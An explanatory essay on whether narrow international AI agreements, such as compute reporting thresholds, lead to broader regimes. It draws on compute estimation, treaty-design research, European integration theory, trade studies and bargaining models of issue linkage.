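# Whether narrow AI agreements, such as compute reporting thresholds, lead to broader regimes

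## What is a compute reporting threshold, and what would count as spillover?

A narrow AI agreement settles one operational question, such as which training runs a developer must report to its government or how two governments will contact each other after a serious accident. It may or may not be binding. It does not resolve the larger disputes over who may build the most capable systems, within what limits, and who checks. A broader regime is a set of rules and institutions that covers more subjects, imposes stricter duties or binds more parties. Some people favour starting with a narrow agreement because they expect trust, data and working habits to build up. Others expect the agreement to stay narrow, or to make a wary government more opposed to anything larger.

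The compute reporting threshold is one of the most discussed narrow measures. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. A party whose compute exceeds the threshold must report certain information to an authority or another party, but remains free to act.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A modern chip performs hundreds of trillions of them every second. Training a language model means running text through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

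Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, derive the usual estimate in two steps. Passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about four. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

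C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens,

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

This total is just under 10^26 FLOP, a common legal threshold, so the developer would not have to report the run under a rule that uses that threshold. Training on about 3.3 trillion more tokens would bring the run up to the threshold.

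The formula is rough but works well. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's estimate (3.8 × 10^25) with a detailed count (4.06 × 10^25) and found a gap of about 6 per cent. The formula needs an important correction for models called mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters on each token, because only the active part counts. If the 500-billion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters on each token, the estimate would fall to 1.8 × 10^25.

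A second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 per cent of it, would perform 9 × 10^25 operations in about 26 days. The two methods draw on different information, so a regulator can use one to check the other.

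Agreeing on what to count is harder. The EU AI Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would count only the main run. Part of their reason was that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. If fine-tuning added 14 per cent to a main run of 9 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.03 × 10^26, so the model would pass a 10^26 threshold only if fine-tuning counted. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, also accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent. For an estimate of 9 × 10^25, that margin gives a range of 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26, which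 includes the threshold.

Two governments can adopt the same numerical threshold and still have different rules if they define it differently. This matters when tracing one agreement's influence on another, because a later text may copy the number without the definition.

### Why regulators chose compute

Much of the case for using compute is that developers plan their chips and data before a large run, so they can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. The estimate can be checked against records afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Chip-hours can be converted into operations. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so universities and small firms stay below the threshold without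 a special exemption.

Capability tests would measure more directly what regulators care about, but they can't be run until a model exists, small changes in a prompt's wording can change their results, and evaluators have no standard method. Compute is only a proxy for danger. A small biology model may be hazardous even if it was trained with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, and any fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve.

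Outsiders can check a reported compute figure, but they don't necessarily do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures from developers and had no independent technical means of verifying them. This may be tolerable domestically, because a regulator can demand records from a company in its own country, but a foreign government usually can't.

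### Report, licence, cap

The legal effect of a compute threshold depends on the rule attached to it. A reporting threshold requires the developer to notify an authority but lets it continue without permission. A licensing threshold requires the developer to get permission before exceeding a set number of operations. A cap prohibits the developer from exceeding that number.

US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, is the clearest example of a reporting threshold. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government of its training plans, describe how it protected the model and share the results of its safety tests. A US proposal of 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required a permit before high-compute models were trained or deployed. The examples of caps come from draft treaties. *International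 Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several, including one by Tolga Bilge that would prohibit development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have fallen below the executive order's reporting threshold but would be illegal under Bilge's treaty.

The EU AI Act does not fit neatly into any of these categories. A provider that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, but it must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider does not need a licence to train the model.

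Reporting rules, licences and caps all depend on the same measurement of compute. A government that can collect and check compute reports already has much of what it needs to enforce a cap, so both supporters and opponents of a cap have a reason to care about reporting. Heim and Koessler advocate using compute as a metric, but they consider it too crude to determine on its own which safety measures a developer must take. They would use it as an "initial filter" to select models for notification and closer testing. They would therefore object if a negotiator tried to turn a reporting threshold into a cap at the same number.

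### What counts as spillover

Spillover is a change in a later or wider agreement, or in a party's position on it, that would not have happened without the narrow agreement. Suppose two governments agree to notify each other of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Their agreement could expand to cover more subjects, such as accidents or model theft. Its duties could become stricter, requiring notice before a run instead of after it, and then a licence. More governments could also join on the same terms. An agreement can expand in one of these ways without the others, and one kind of expansion can hinder another. For example, the governments may have to loosen the duties to attract more members.

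Backlash is the opposite effect, in which the narrow agreement makes a party resist a wider one or demand more in exchange for it. Suppose one of the two governments discloses its largest training runs, and the other uses the disclosures to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. The first government now has a new reason to refuse the next request.

Wider coverage does not by itself count as spillover. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Nobody had changed the text or conceded anything. Renewing an agreement unchanged is not spillover either, because it extends the agreement's life without broadening it.

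### Why one agreement after another proves little

Suppose that the two governments agree on notification in the first year and on licensing in the fourth. The notification agreement may have led to the licensing agreement, but the same sequence could occur without spillover. Both governments may have grown more afraid of the technology and taken the easier step first. Or an AI system may have done serious damage in the third year, which would have driven them to licensing anyway.

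To separate these histories, it helps to ask whether the negotiators of the later agreement cited, reused or depended on the earlier one, and whether the change occurred where the common cause alone would not have produced it.

A treaty's citation of an earlier agreement is weak evidence of spillover, because diplomats will readily quote a precedent for something they had already decided to do. Reuse of the earlier agreement's provisions is better evidence, especially when the borrowed detail is arbitrary. For example, the Commission's guidelines exclude compute spent on generating publicly accessible synthetic data. If a later treaty contained the same exclusion, copying would be the most likely explanation, since fear of AI may explain why a government wants a compute threshold but hardly explains that detail. Dependence is stronger evidence still. If inspectors enforce a cap using reports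 filed under an earlier agreement, they could not enforce it that way without that agreement.

Even when a later agreement clearly borrows from an earlier one, the earlier one may have influenced only its form. The parties might have signed it anyway, with a different definition. Answering the second question therefore requires a comparison, ideally with governments that faced the same danger without the earlier agreement. If they adopted the same stricter rule at about the same time, the agreement probably had little effect. Timing can also help, since an incident cannot explain a change that came before it. If people feared AI in general but only the activity with a reporting procedure became subject to stricter duties, the procedure probably mattered, unless that activity was the easiest to regulate, which would explain both the procedure and the stricter duties.

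Claims of backlash have to meet the same standard, usually with less evidence. When a government refuses a further agreement, there is no new treaty text to compare with the earlier one, and governments give many different public reasons for refusing.

Existing proposals for AI treaties allow a small trial of the test. Scholefield and colleagues write that the thresholds in the EU AI Act, the US executive order and a vetoed California bill set a precedent for international proposals. The proposals do use compute thresholds, but mostly at different levels. The earlier thresholds are 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, while those in the proposals reviewed start at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25, so only the highest matches any of the earlier ones. Legislators and treaty drafters could also each have chosen compute independently because it is easy to measure. The laws and the bill may have set a precedent,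 but this evidence can't establish that they did. The drafters are also researchers and campaigners, whose choices are a poor guide to what governments would accept in negotiations.

### No international agreement to observe yet

As of December 2026, there appears to be no binding international agreement on reporting training compute. In April, Ansari described international compute proposals as "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", and nothing announced at the US–China summits since then creates a duty to report a training run. In September the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, which War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes as voluntary confidence-building, without enforcement or verification. In Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts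 to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi Jinping called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

The EU AI Act is the closest to an exception, since its notification duty applies across 27 countries. But it is legislation backed by a common regulator and court, which makes it a poor model for an agreement between rivals. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers is international, but it is voluntary and proposes no compute threshold.

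Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements between the United States and China to take a long time. They also note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Without such a requirement, the US government may not have this information to share with China.

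The evidence on spillover must therefore come from theory, from older agreements in fields such as arms control and banking, from national AI laws and from the US–China talks. Theory can describe how a narrow agreement might alter a later negotiation, but not how often it does. The older agreements have known outcomes, but they don't cover AI. National AI laws do, but a legislature can copy a foreign threshold without another country's consent, which a treaty requires. The US–China talks concern AI and involve the right parties, but they have very little history so far.

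## How can a concession in one negotiation change positions in another?

Suppose two rival governments, A and B, agree to notify each other of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. B would rather have disclosed nothing, so its signature is a concession. Two years later, A proposes that both governments require a licence for such runs. B may now find it harder to refuse because of what it expects A to insist on, what A has learned about it, the staff and records both governments now have, the domestic groups that want to go further, or the wording of the first agreement. The concession may also make no difference, or it may give B a reason to resist more firmly.

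### Precedent as a focal point

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why precedent is influential in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked a small group of people where and when they would go if they had to meet someone in New York, with no agreed place and no way to communicate. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They picked these because they expected the other person to pick them. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

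Thomas Schelling thought that open bargaining often ends at a conspicuous outcome. Two parties usually have a range of deals that both prefer to no deal. Each concedes only as much as it must, which depends on how much it expects the other to concede. A conspicuous outcome settles these expectations because a party that concedes beyond it has no obvious place to stop. Such an outcome can be a round number, a river on a map or the terms of the last agreement.

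In the example, A might want licences to start at 10^25 FLOP and B at 10^27. If both would accept anything in between, they will probably settle on 10^26, which their officials already use. But if B rejects licensing at any threshold, the precedent gives it no reason to accept it. Schelling's argument therefore predicts that later agreements will borrow conspicuous features of earlier ones, but it gives little reason to expect stricter duties and may even give a reason against them. Schelling observed that enemies at war could keep to a rule of "no gas" without negotiating, whereas a rule allowing some gas would raise questions of how much and where. A rule that requires reporting but not permission is also a clear line, and B can defend it by asking where permission requirements would end.

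Schelling's question about where to meet someone in New York shows how people coordinate when their interests coincide. For treaties, where interests conflict, the evidence is indirect. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, point out that standard contract language can become a focal point, which parties insert when they disagree. The draft AI treaties that departed from the thresholds already in law are only weak evidence against Schelling's account of focal points, because someone drafting a treaty alone doesn't have to consider what an opponent expects.

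### Does giving way on one issue signal weakness on others?

Governments sometimes refuse small concessions for fear of inviting larger demands. Schelling described how a negotiator can use this fear to make his refusal more believable, by saying that a concession would make the other side think him less firm in every other negotiation. On this view, a government that agrees to notifications shows the other side that it yields under pressure, and the other side then asks for more.

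Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, challenged many scholars' assumption that a state has a single reputation for cooperation, so that breaking one agreement makes it a less attractive partner in all the others. They argued that the costs of compliance vary over time, and do so differently for different agreements. A mild recession, for example, may make it harder for a state to repay its loans but no harder to comply with a pesticide treaty.

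The value of an agreement matters too. Suppose a state gains 10 units a year from one agreement and 4 from another, and the cost of complying with each varies between 2 and 8. In a year when the cost reaches 6, the state breaks the less valuable agreement and keeps the other. This breach should not lead an observer to expect the state to abandon the agreement worth 10, but a breach of that agreement would be good reason to worry about the one worth 4. Downs and Jones conclude that a breach should change expectations only about agreements whose costs fluctuate for similar reasons and which the state values no more than the one it broke.

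Downs and Jones's essay is a theoretical argument, but it fits two observations. The same state often keeps some agreements much more reliably than others, which would be odd if every breach damaged all its relationships. Downs and Jones also found that examples of a breach in one area ruining a state's reputation in every other were "virtually nonexistent in the literature". They treat sanctions in an unrelated area as coercion rather than as examples of such a loss of reputation. A state that doubts its partner's reliability protects itself where the next breach would hurt it most, while a state that wants to force a change of behaviour imposes sanctions where they will hurt the other side most. The United States threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) over human rights, but did not simultaneously threaten to keep it out of environmental or arms agreements.

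This does not fully answer the fear of looking weak. B has conceded without breaking a promise, so A might draw conclusions about B's resolve, or how much pressure it can withstand, rather than its reliability. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argued that observers tend to attribute an adversary's retreat to its circumstances, so retreating need not earn it a reputation for weakness. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, think that conduct can carry over from one arena to another, even from domestic politics to international crises. In their theory, the extent depends on how similar the costs are and how salient the issue is.

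If inferences from one concession to another depend on how similar the sacrifices are, A should learn little about B's position on licensing from B's agreement to notifications. Notifications require B to give up some secrecy, whereas licensing would require it to give up some control over its own industry. A can learn more about whether B would accept slightly more disclosure, such as giving notice before a run instead of after it. B therefore has more reason to fear a reputation for weakness when the next demand differs only slightly from the last.

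Reputation can also help a narrow agreement grow. Downs and Jones expect governments to test new states on modest agreements before entering ones where a breach would do serious damage, and they expect something similar with new regimes. AI is new enough that such a test would be useful. If B reports honestly for several years, A has some reason to trust it in a broader agreement. But A would first need a way to check the reports, and Ansari found that existing compute rules lack one.

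### Capacity

Robert Keohane made the general case for this mechanism in *After Hegemony* (1984). Governments that set up an international regime have to agree on definitions, appoint officials and learn each other's procedures. After that, adding another issue takes less effort than starting again.

Suppose it costs 10 units to set up an office to receive and check compute reports. A licensing system built from scratch would cost 15, including the same 10 for checking. Once the office exists, licensing costs only 5 more. Governments that value licensing at 8 would now introduce it, although they would not have built it from scratch. Governments that value it at 3, or oppose it, would still not introduce it.

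An agreement that grows through capacity should therefore expand into areas that its existing staff and data can handle. Compute reports could support a licence or a cap, but they would be much less useful for an agreement on autonomous weapons, which may need little training compute. The effects of capacity are easier to trace than those of reputation because outsiders can see when one agreement relies on another's records.

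Environmental agreements provide some examples. According to Gehring and Oberthür (2008), in *Interplay*, knowledge from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer informed the design of several parts of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. According to Oberthür and Gehring (2006), in *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance*, a European Union directive on nitrates helped governments carry out declarations they had made on the North Sea.

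The savings depend on governments sharing the institution. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that governments pay for separate meetings, reports and secretariats under hundreds of environmental agreements, some of which overlap. They see a similar problem in AI, where several organisations each have to hire machine-learning experts, who are in high demand. If separate offices handle compute reports, incidents and chips, a fourth agreement may cost as much as the first. An established institution can also be hard to change, as the International Labour Organization found when it tried to reform its membership and rule-making procedures in the 1990s.

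### Constituencies and functional pressure

The idea that a narrow agreement can create demand for a wider one comes mainly from studies of European integration. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the political scientist Ernst Haas examined the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951. An independent High Authority supervised a common market in the two industries. Haas identified two kinds of pressure for further integration. Coal and steel depended on transport, wages and taxes, so a common market in them created problems that the Community had no power to solve. Companies, trade unions and political parties also began to organise around the High Authority and look to it for benefits. The German Social Democrats voted against the Community but later supported further integration.

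Leon Lindberg applied the idea of spillover to the European Economic Community in *The Political Dynamics of European Economic Integration* (1963). He used the term for cases where governments could secure their original goal only by taking further action, which then created a need for still more. For example, if governments open their borders to farm goods but keep separate price supports, subsidised produce flows into neighbouring markets. The governments then have to agree on prices or close the borders again.

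The theory predicts that an agreement will expand into closely connected subjects, under pressure from organised groups that benefit from it. The early history partly fits this prediction. The same six countries founded the wider Economic Community in 1957, but in 1954, after the first agreement, the French parliament had rejected a European Defence Community.

Stanley Hoffmann based his objection on this difference. In *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), he argued that governments will accept uncertain results in economic matters, where a loss may bring a later gain, but not in matters of security and sovereignty. A steel agreement, however useful, can't compensate a government for losing control of its army. France had given him a further example in 1965 by boycotting meetings of the Community's Council of Ministers, partly to resist majority voting.

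Haas came to accept much of this criticism and in 1975 published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. Other scholars revised the theory rather than abandon it. Philippe Schmitter's *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (1970) treated spillover as one possibility among several. Members might instead add subjects without giving the common institutions more authority, add authority without adding subjects, or retreat. Wayne Sandholtz and Alec Stone Sweet argued in *European Integration and Supranational Governance* (1998) that people who trade across borders demand common rules, and that courts and officials who apply those rules then extend them. Andrew Moravcsik's *The Choice for Europe* (1998) instead explained the major treaties by national economic interests and relative bargaining power.

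European monetary union counts against a strict version of Hoffmann's objection. In 1999 eleven countries gave up control of their currencies, which are as central to sovereignty as anything except defence. Defence has stayed largely with national governments, as he expected. A more awkward problem for the theory is that scholars developed it from the European Communities and then tested it mostly on the same case.

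The European case is an optimistic guide for A and B. They have no High Authority with its own staff and powers, and companies in one country can't easily lobby the other's government. Domestic groups might still take an interest. For example, a developer that already has to report its training runs may want its foreign competitors to report theirs, but that would create pressure to add members, not to impose stricter duties. Governments also increasingly treat the most capable models as security assets, so a licence would run into Hoffmann's objection sooner than a common steel price did.

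### Copied treaty text

Negotiators usually start from existing text. A trade agreement that Canada signed with Peru in 2008 contained annexes listing the goods and services that Colombia would open to Canadian bidders. Canada was negotiating with Colombia at about the same time, and Allee and Elsig, who found the mistake, think someone pasted in the wrong country's text.

To measure how common copying is, Allee and Elsig collected 211 English-language bilateral trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009. They removed most annexes and the opening and closing sentences, then compared each agreement with those that already existed, making 22,351 comparisons. Software counted text as matching when at least five consecutive words were the same. The median overlap between an agreement and its closest match was 69 per cent, and the mean was 58 per cent. Six agreements took more than 95 per cent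 of their text from one other treaty. Counting only whole matching sentences lowered the overlap by about 10 per cent on average.

At least a hundred agreements copied 80 per cent or more of their contents, according to the abstract of the later published study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019). Copying was most common among governments with little capacity and among powerful states that wanted to spread their preferred rules. The working paper shows that in nearly all the most extreme cases a country had copied from its own earlier treaty.

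Once A has a notification agreement with B, it will probably offer much the same text to other governments, which is a plausible way for a narrow agreement to gain members. But Allee and Elsig's study gives much weaker support for the idea that the first treaty caused the later ones. The second- and third-closest matches often shared 80 per cent or more of the text as well, and Allee and Elsig acknowledge that a later agreement might have looked much the same even if its closest match had never existed. They had also not yet examined which provisions countries copied, and they suspected that the least important might be copied most.

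*Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements* (Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, 2019) uses a sample of 348 trade agreements and describes standard text appearing alongside provisions tailored to the parties. An AI treaty could reuse an existing definition of compute and an existing reporting form while its drafters negotiated the licensing provisions word by word.

Earlier agreements might also influence the design of later ones that don't reuse their wording. In *Design in Context*, Copelovitch and Putnam (2014) argue that theories of treaty design had neglected the existing agreements between prospective partners. If governments design treaties to make their promises credible, a design that worked before should affect the terms of the next treaty. Those terms need not be stricter, since partners whose first agreement went well might decide that they need fewer safeguards in the second.

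### How later practice can change a rule

An agreement can also widen without a new text. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways international rules may come to cover AI. Governments can reinterpret an existing rule, for example by applying the humanitarian-law principle of proportionality to autonomous weapons. They can add to an existing treaty, as they did in 2015 by amending the 1968 Vienna Road Traffic Convention to deal with automated vehicles. Or they can create new rules.

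The main rule on reinterpretation is Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, any later practice that establishes such agreement, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between them.

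Practice can differ greatly from a treaty's wording. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for the Security Council's substantive decisions, which could easily be read to mean that an abstention blocks a decision. For years the Council's members did not treat abstentions that way, and the International Court of Justice accepted their practice in its 1971 opinion on Namibia.

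Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, later practice counts in interpreting a treaty only if it establishes that the parties agree, so one government's habits are not enough. If A and B both report fine-tuning for several years, and both regard it as part of a "training run", their practice could settle what the term means. It could hardly turn a duty to notify into a duty to obtain a licence. Article 31 also does not apply directly to a non-binding arrangement, because that is not a treaty. China is a party to the Convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, although it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law.

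### How often do agreements help or hinder each other?

The broadest count of cases in which one institution influenced another comes from environmental policy, where Oberthür and Gehring led a project at four European institutes between 2000 and 2003. The project broke down the relations between institutions into single cases, each with a source institution, a target institution, and one causal path between them. Governments might learn something from the source institution, its members' commitments might change what they wanted in the target institution, or the source institution might change behaviour in a way that affected the target's work.

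The project examined 163 cases involving international institutions and EU laws. Gehring and Oberthür report that most produced synergy and only about a quarter produced clear disruption. Most disruption was unintended. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, rewarded countries for absorbing carbon, which could encourage plantations of a single fast-growing tree species at the expense of the varied forests that the Convention on Biological Diversity aims to protect. Gehring and Oberthür suggest that earlier research made conflict look more common because it concentrated on politically prominent disputes.

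These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that most narrow agreements grow. Synergy means that one institution supported another's policy, which can happen without any new subject, duty or member. Many of the cases also concerned EU laws, which common institutions support. In about 30 per cent of cases, governments benefited from an effect but did nothing to build on it.

Fear of breaking WTO rules discouraged negotiators from using trade restrictions to enforce environmental agreements, which scholars call a chilling effect. Yet by 2008 more than twenty environmental agreements contained trade measures. Their drafters had learned to design restrictions that WTO members could accept, partly by not discriminating against countries outside the agreement, and the WTO had become more tolerant of such restrictions. An AI agreement might likewise have to work within existing rules before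 it could change them.

### Regional trade deals and wider tariff cuts

Economists have studied a closer parallel in tariff agreements. Governments often cut tariffs for a few partners before, or instead of, cutting them for everyone. Two well-known studies reached opposite conclusions about whether these smaller agreements lead to larger ones.

Nuno Limão's *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (2006) examines US tariffs around the Uruguay Round, the worldwide trade negotiation that ended in 1994. It found that the United States had cut its general tariffs less on goods it imported under preferential agreements than on other goods. Limão's explanation was that the United States granted these preferences partly in return for cooperation on other matters, and cutting the same tariffs for every country would make the preferences worth less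 to its partners.

*Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization toward Nonmembers?* (Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas, 2008) uses industry-level data from ten Latin American countries between 1990 and 2001. When a government lowered the tariff on a product for its regional partners, it tended to lower the tariff for other countries too. Once regional imports enter freely, a high tariff on everyone else protects domestic producers less and mainly pushes buyers towards a more expensive regional supplier. The effect did not appear in customs unions, whose members share an external tariff and cannot easily change it alone.

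Both studies can be right because they cover different countries, periods and types of tariff cut. Limão examined cuts that a large economy negotiated with the rest of the world, whereas the Latin American governments could often reduce tariffs on their own. In both explanations, the narrow deal changes the value of a wider one. If country A gave country B access to advanced chips in return for compute reports, B would have a reason to keep other countries from getting the same terms. B would have no such privilege to protect if the agreement only exchanged reports.

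### When fear of a precedent prevents the small deal

The mechanisms so far start from a signed agreement, but parties that expect an agreement to influence later ones may never sign it. James Fearon supplied the reasoning in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He divided cooperation into two stages, bargaining over terms and enforcing the result. A long future makes enforcement easier, because a government that cheats loses many years of benefits. But it also makes good terms more valuable, so each government has more reason to hold out for them.

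In a simplified version, a government should hold out for another year if

p × v × T > c

where p is the chance that the other side gives way during that year, v is the annual value of the better terms, T is the number of years they will last, and c is the cost of the delay. Suppose that p is one in five, v is 1 and c is 3. If the terms will last 5 years, the expected gain from holding out is 1, so the government should settle. If they will last 30 years, the expected gain is 6, and it should keep bargaining. The other side can make the same calculation, which is how negotiations drag on even when both would gain from a deal.

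Suppose B believes that 10^26 FLOP, once accepted as the reporting threshold, will also become the licensing threshold. The better terms will then last longer and matter more, so v and T both rise. B will bargain over the reporting threshold as if it were a licensing threshold. Technical talks that ought to take months may stall, and B may demand a clause saying that the agreement does not prejudice its later positions.

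Fearon's model explains why this could happen but not how often it does, and the frequency is hard to measure with ordinary data. When a negotiation fails, there is no treaty for Allee and Elsig's software to compare and no working institution for Oberthür and Gehring to study. Their evidence on how agreements affect each other therefore omits the agreements that governments refused because they feared those effects.

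### When a partial deal relieves the pressure for a full one

A successful small agreement can also reduce the demand for a larger one. Philip Levy modelled this for trade in *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements* (1997). Suppose the deciding voters would gain 5 units from a worldwide agreement and 6 from a deal with one partner. They would approve the worldwide agreement if it came first. Once they have the partner deal, they will vote against the worldwide agreement because it would leave them 1 unit worse off.

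The partial deal can have this effect even when people value it less than the full one. Suppose the partial deal is worth 3 units, the full one is worth 5, and the political burden of negotiating the full one is 3. With nothing in place, the full deal offers a net gain of 2. After the partial deal, the full one adds only 2 units, which is less than the burden of negotiating it, so a leader has no reason to pursue it. Similarly, a notification agreement might calm public fear of AI enough that a dispute over licensing no longer seems worth the trouble. If the agreement doesn't calm that fear, or if its reports reveal how dangerous the training runs are, demand for licensing could rise instead.

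Cihon and colleagues warn that a central AI institution that survives without being effective "may become a blockade against better efforts". If it fails publicly, it may also damage confidence in later, better proposals. Similarly, governments could point to a weak reporting system as proof that they have already acted.

The same paper gives a reason for starting small anyway, since powerful states may refuse a comprehensive agreement but still accept parts of it. Some scholars think this happened with the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which obtained non-binding commitments from governments that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Whether the partnership helped on balance depends on whether those governments would otherwise have come under enough pressure to accept binding limits.

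## When does tying issues together help agreement, and when does it block it?

A government that dislikes a narrow agreement can ask for something else in return for signing it. Suppose the United States wants a reporting threshold for training runs and China wants licences to buy advanced chips. They could negotiate these subjects separately, or make agreement on one depend on agreement on the other, which scholars call issue linkage. Linkage can produce a broader agreement than separate negotiations would, but it can also block a narrow agreement that both governments would otherwise have signed.

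### Packages that pass and packages that fail

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett made the basic case for linkage in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). An agreement may bring large total gains and still fail because one party loses by it. Governments rarely pay each other cash for policy concessions, but a second agreement that favours the losing party can compensate it instead.

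With invented payoffs, the two subjects might look like this:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | +4 | −1 |
| Chip licences | −2 | +5 |
| Both together | +2 | +4 |

China would refuse the reporting rule on its own, and the United States would refuse the licences. Both would accept the package.

The package works because each subject helps one side more than it hurts the other, and the two favour opposite sides. If the reporting rule were instead worth +2 to the United States and +1 to China, they would sign it on its own. But if China also insisted on chip licences worth +5 to China and −6 to the United States, the package would leave the United States at −4. It would refuse, and both governments would lose a reporting rule that they wanted. James Sebenius showed more generally in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding an issue can create room for agreement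 or eliminate it. Negotiators can sometimes make progress by dropping an issue.

China's insistence in this example can make sense if China is unsure how much the United States would lose from the licences. If the loss is only 1, the package is worth +1 to the United States and +6 to China, and it would pass. Insisting gets China 6 if the loss is low and nothing if it is high, while settling for the reporting rule gets it 1 for certain. China should therefore insist whenever it thinks the chance of a low loss is better than one in six. If it puts that chance at one in five, it will insist even though it thinks the talks have a four in five chance of failing.

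A wider agenda can also reduce this uncertainty. In talks on a single issue, every government has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares, so others learn little from its statements. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) finds that governments negotiating over two or more issues can sometimes show credibly, through statements alone, which issue matters more to them. A plausible reason is that a government that stresses one issue implicitly offers to give way on another.

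Signing a narrow agreement on an easy issue first can use up the concession that would have secured a broader one. Suppose that reporting is worth +4 to the United States and +1 to China, and that licences are worth −2 to the United States and +5 to China. If the two governments sign the reporting rule first, the United States has no reason to grant the licences later. If China instead holds out for both, the United States accepts a package worth +2 to itself and +6 to China.

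*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi 2018), a survey of this research, describes a related effect that the economist Brian Copeland found in a model of trade and pollution. In the model, countries that export pollution-intensive goods want a binding commitment to free trade before they negotiate over pollution, because free trade indirectly commits them to pollute more and so strengthens their position in the pollution negotiation. The importing countries would rather negotiate both issues together.

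In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), Ernst Haas distinguished between two kinds of linkage. A tactical linkage joins unrelated issues to gain leverage. A substantive linkage rests on a shared belief that the issues affect each other, so that governments could not handle one properly without the other. If the United States offered to drop a furniture tariff in return for compute reports, the linkage would be tactical. Linking compute reports to chip sales would be at least partly substantive, because records of who holds the chips could help to check the reports. Haas thought that substantive linkage gave a regime a firmer basis. A government that agreed only because of leverage has little reason to stay in the regime once the leverage is gone.

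### Using one agreement to enforce another

The payoffs so far hold only if governments keep their promises. No court can make the United States or China do so, and each will comply only while it would lose more by cheating than it would gain. A government that cheats usually loses the other side's cooperation.

To compare a gain now with a loss later, economists multiply each future round by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.8, cooperation worth 1 in every future round is worth

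0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4

today. Suppose that a government has two agreements with another, each worth 1 a round. Cheating on issue A would gain it 2, which is less than 4, so agreement A holds. Cheating on issue B would gain it 5, so agreement B fails. Now suppose that cheating on either ends both. The government will cheat on both if it cheats at all, and would gain 7. It would lose 8, so both agreements hold.

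Suppose agreement A has 2 units of deterrence to spare and agreement B is 1 unit short. Linking them can let A's surplus cover B's shortfall. Giancarlo Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes this as reallocating slack enforcement power. Susanne Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* extends the idea to domestic politics, where a broken promise at home can trigger a breakdown of cooperation abroad, and vice versa.

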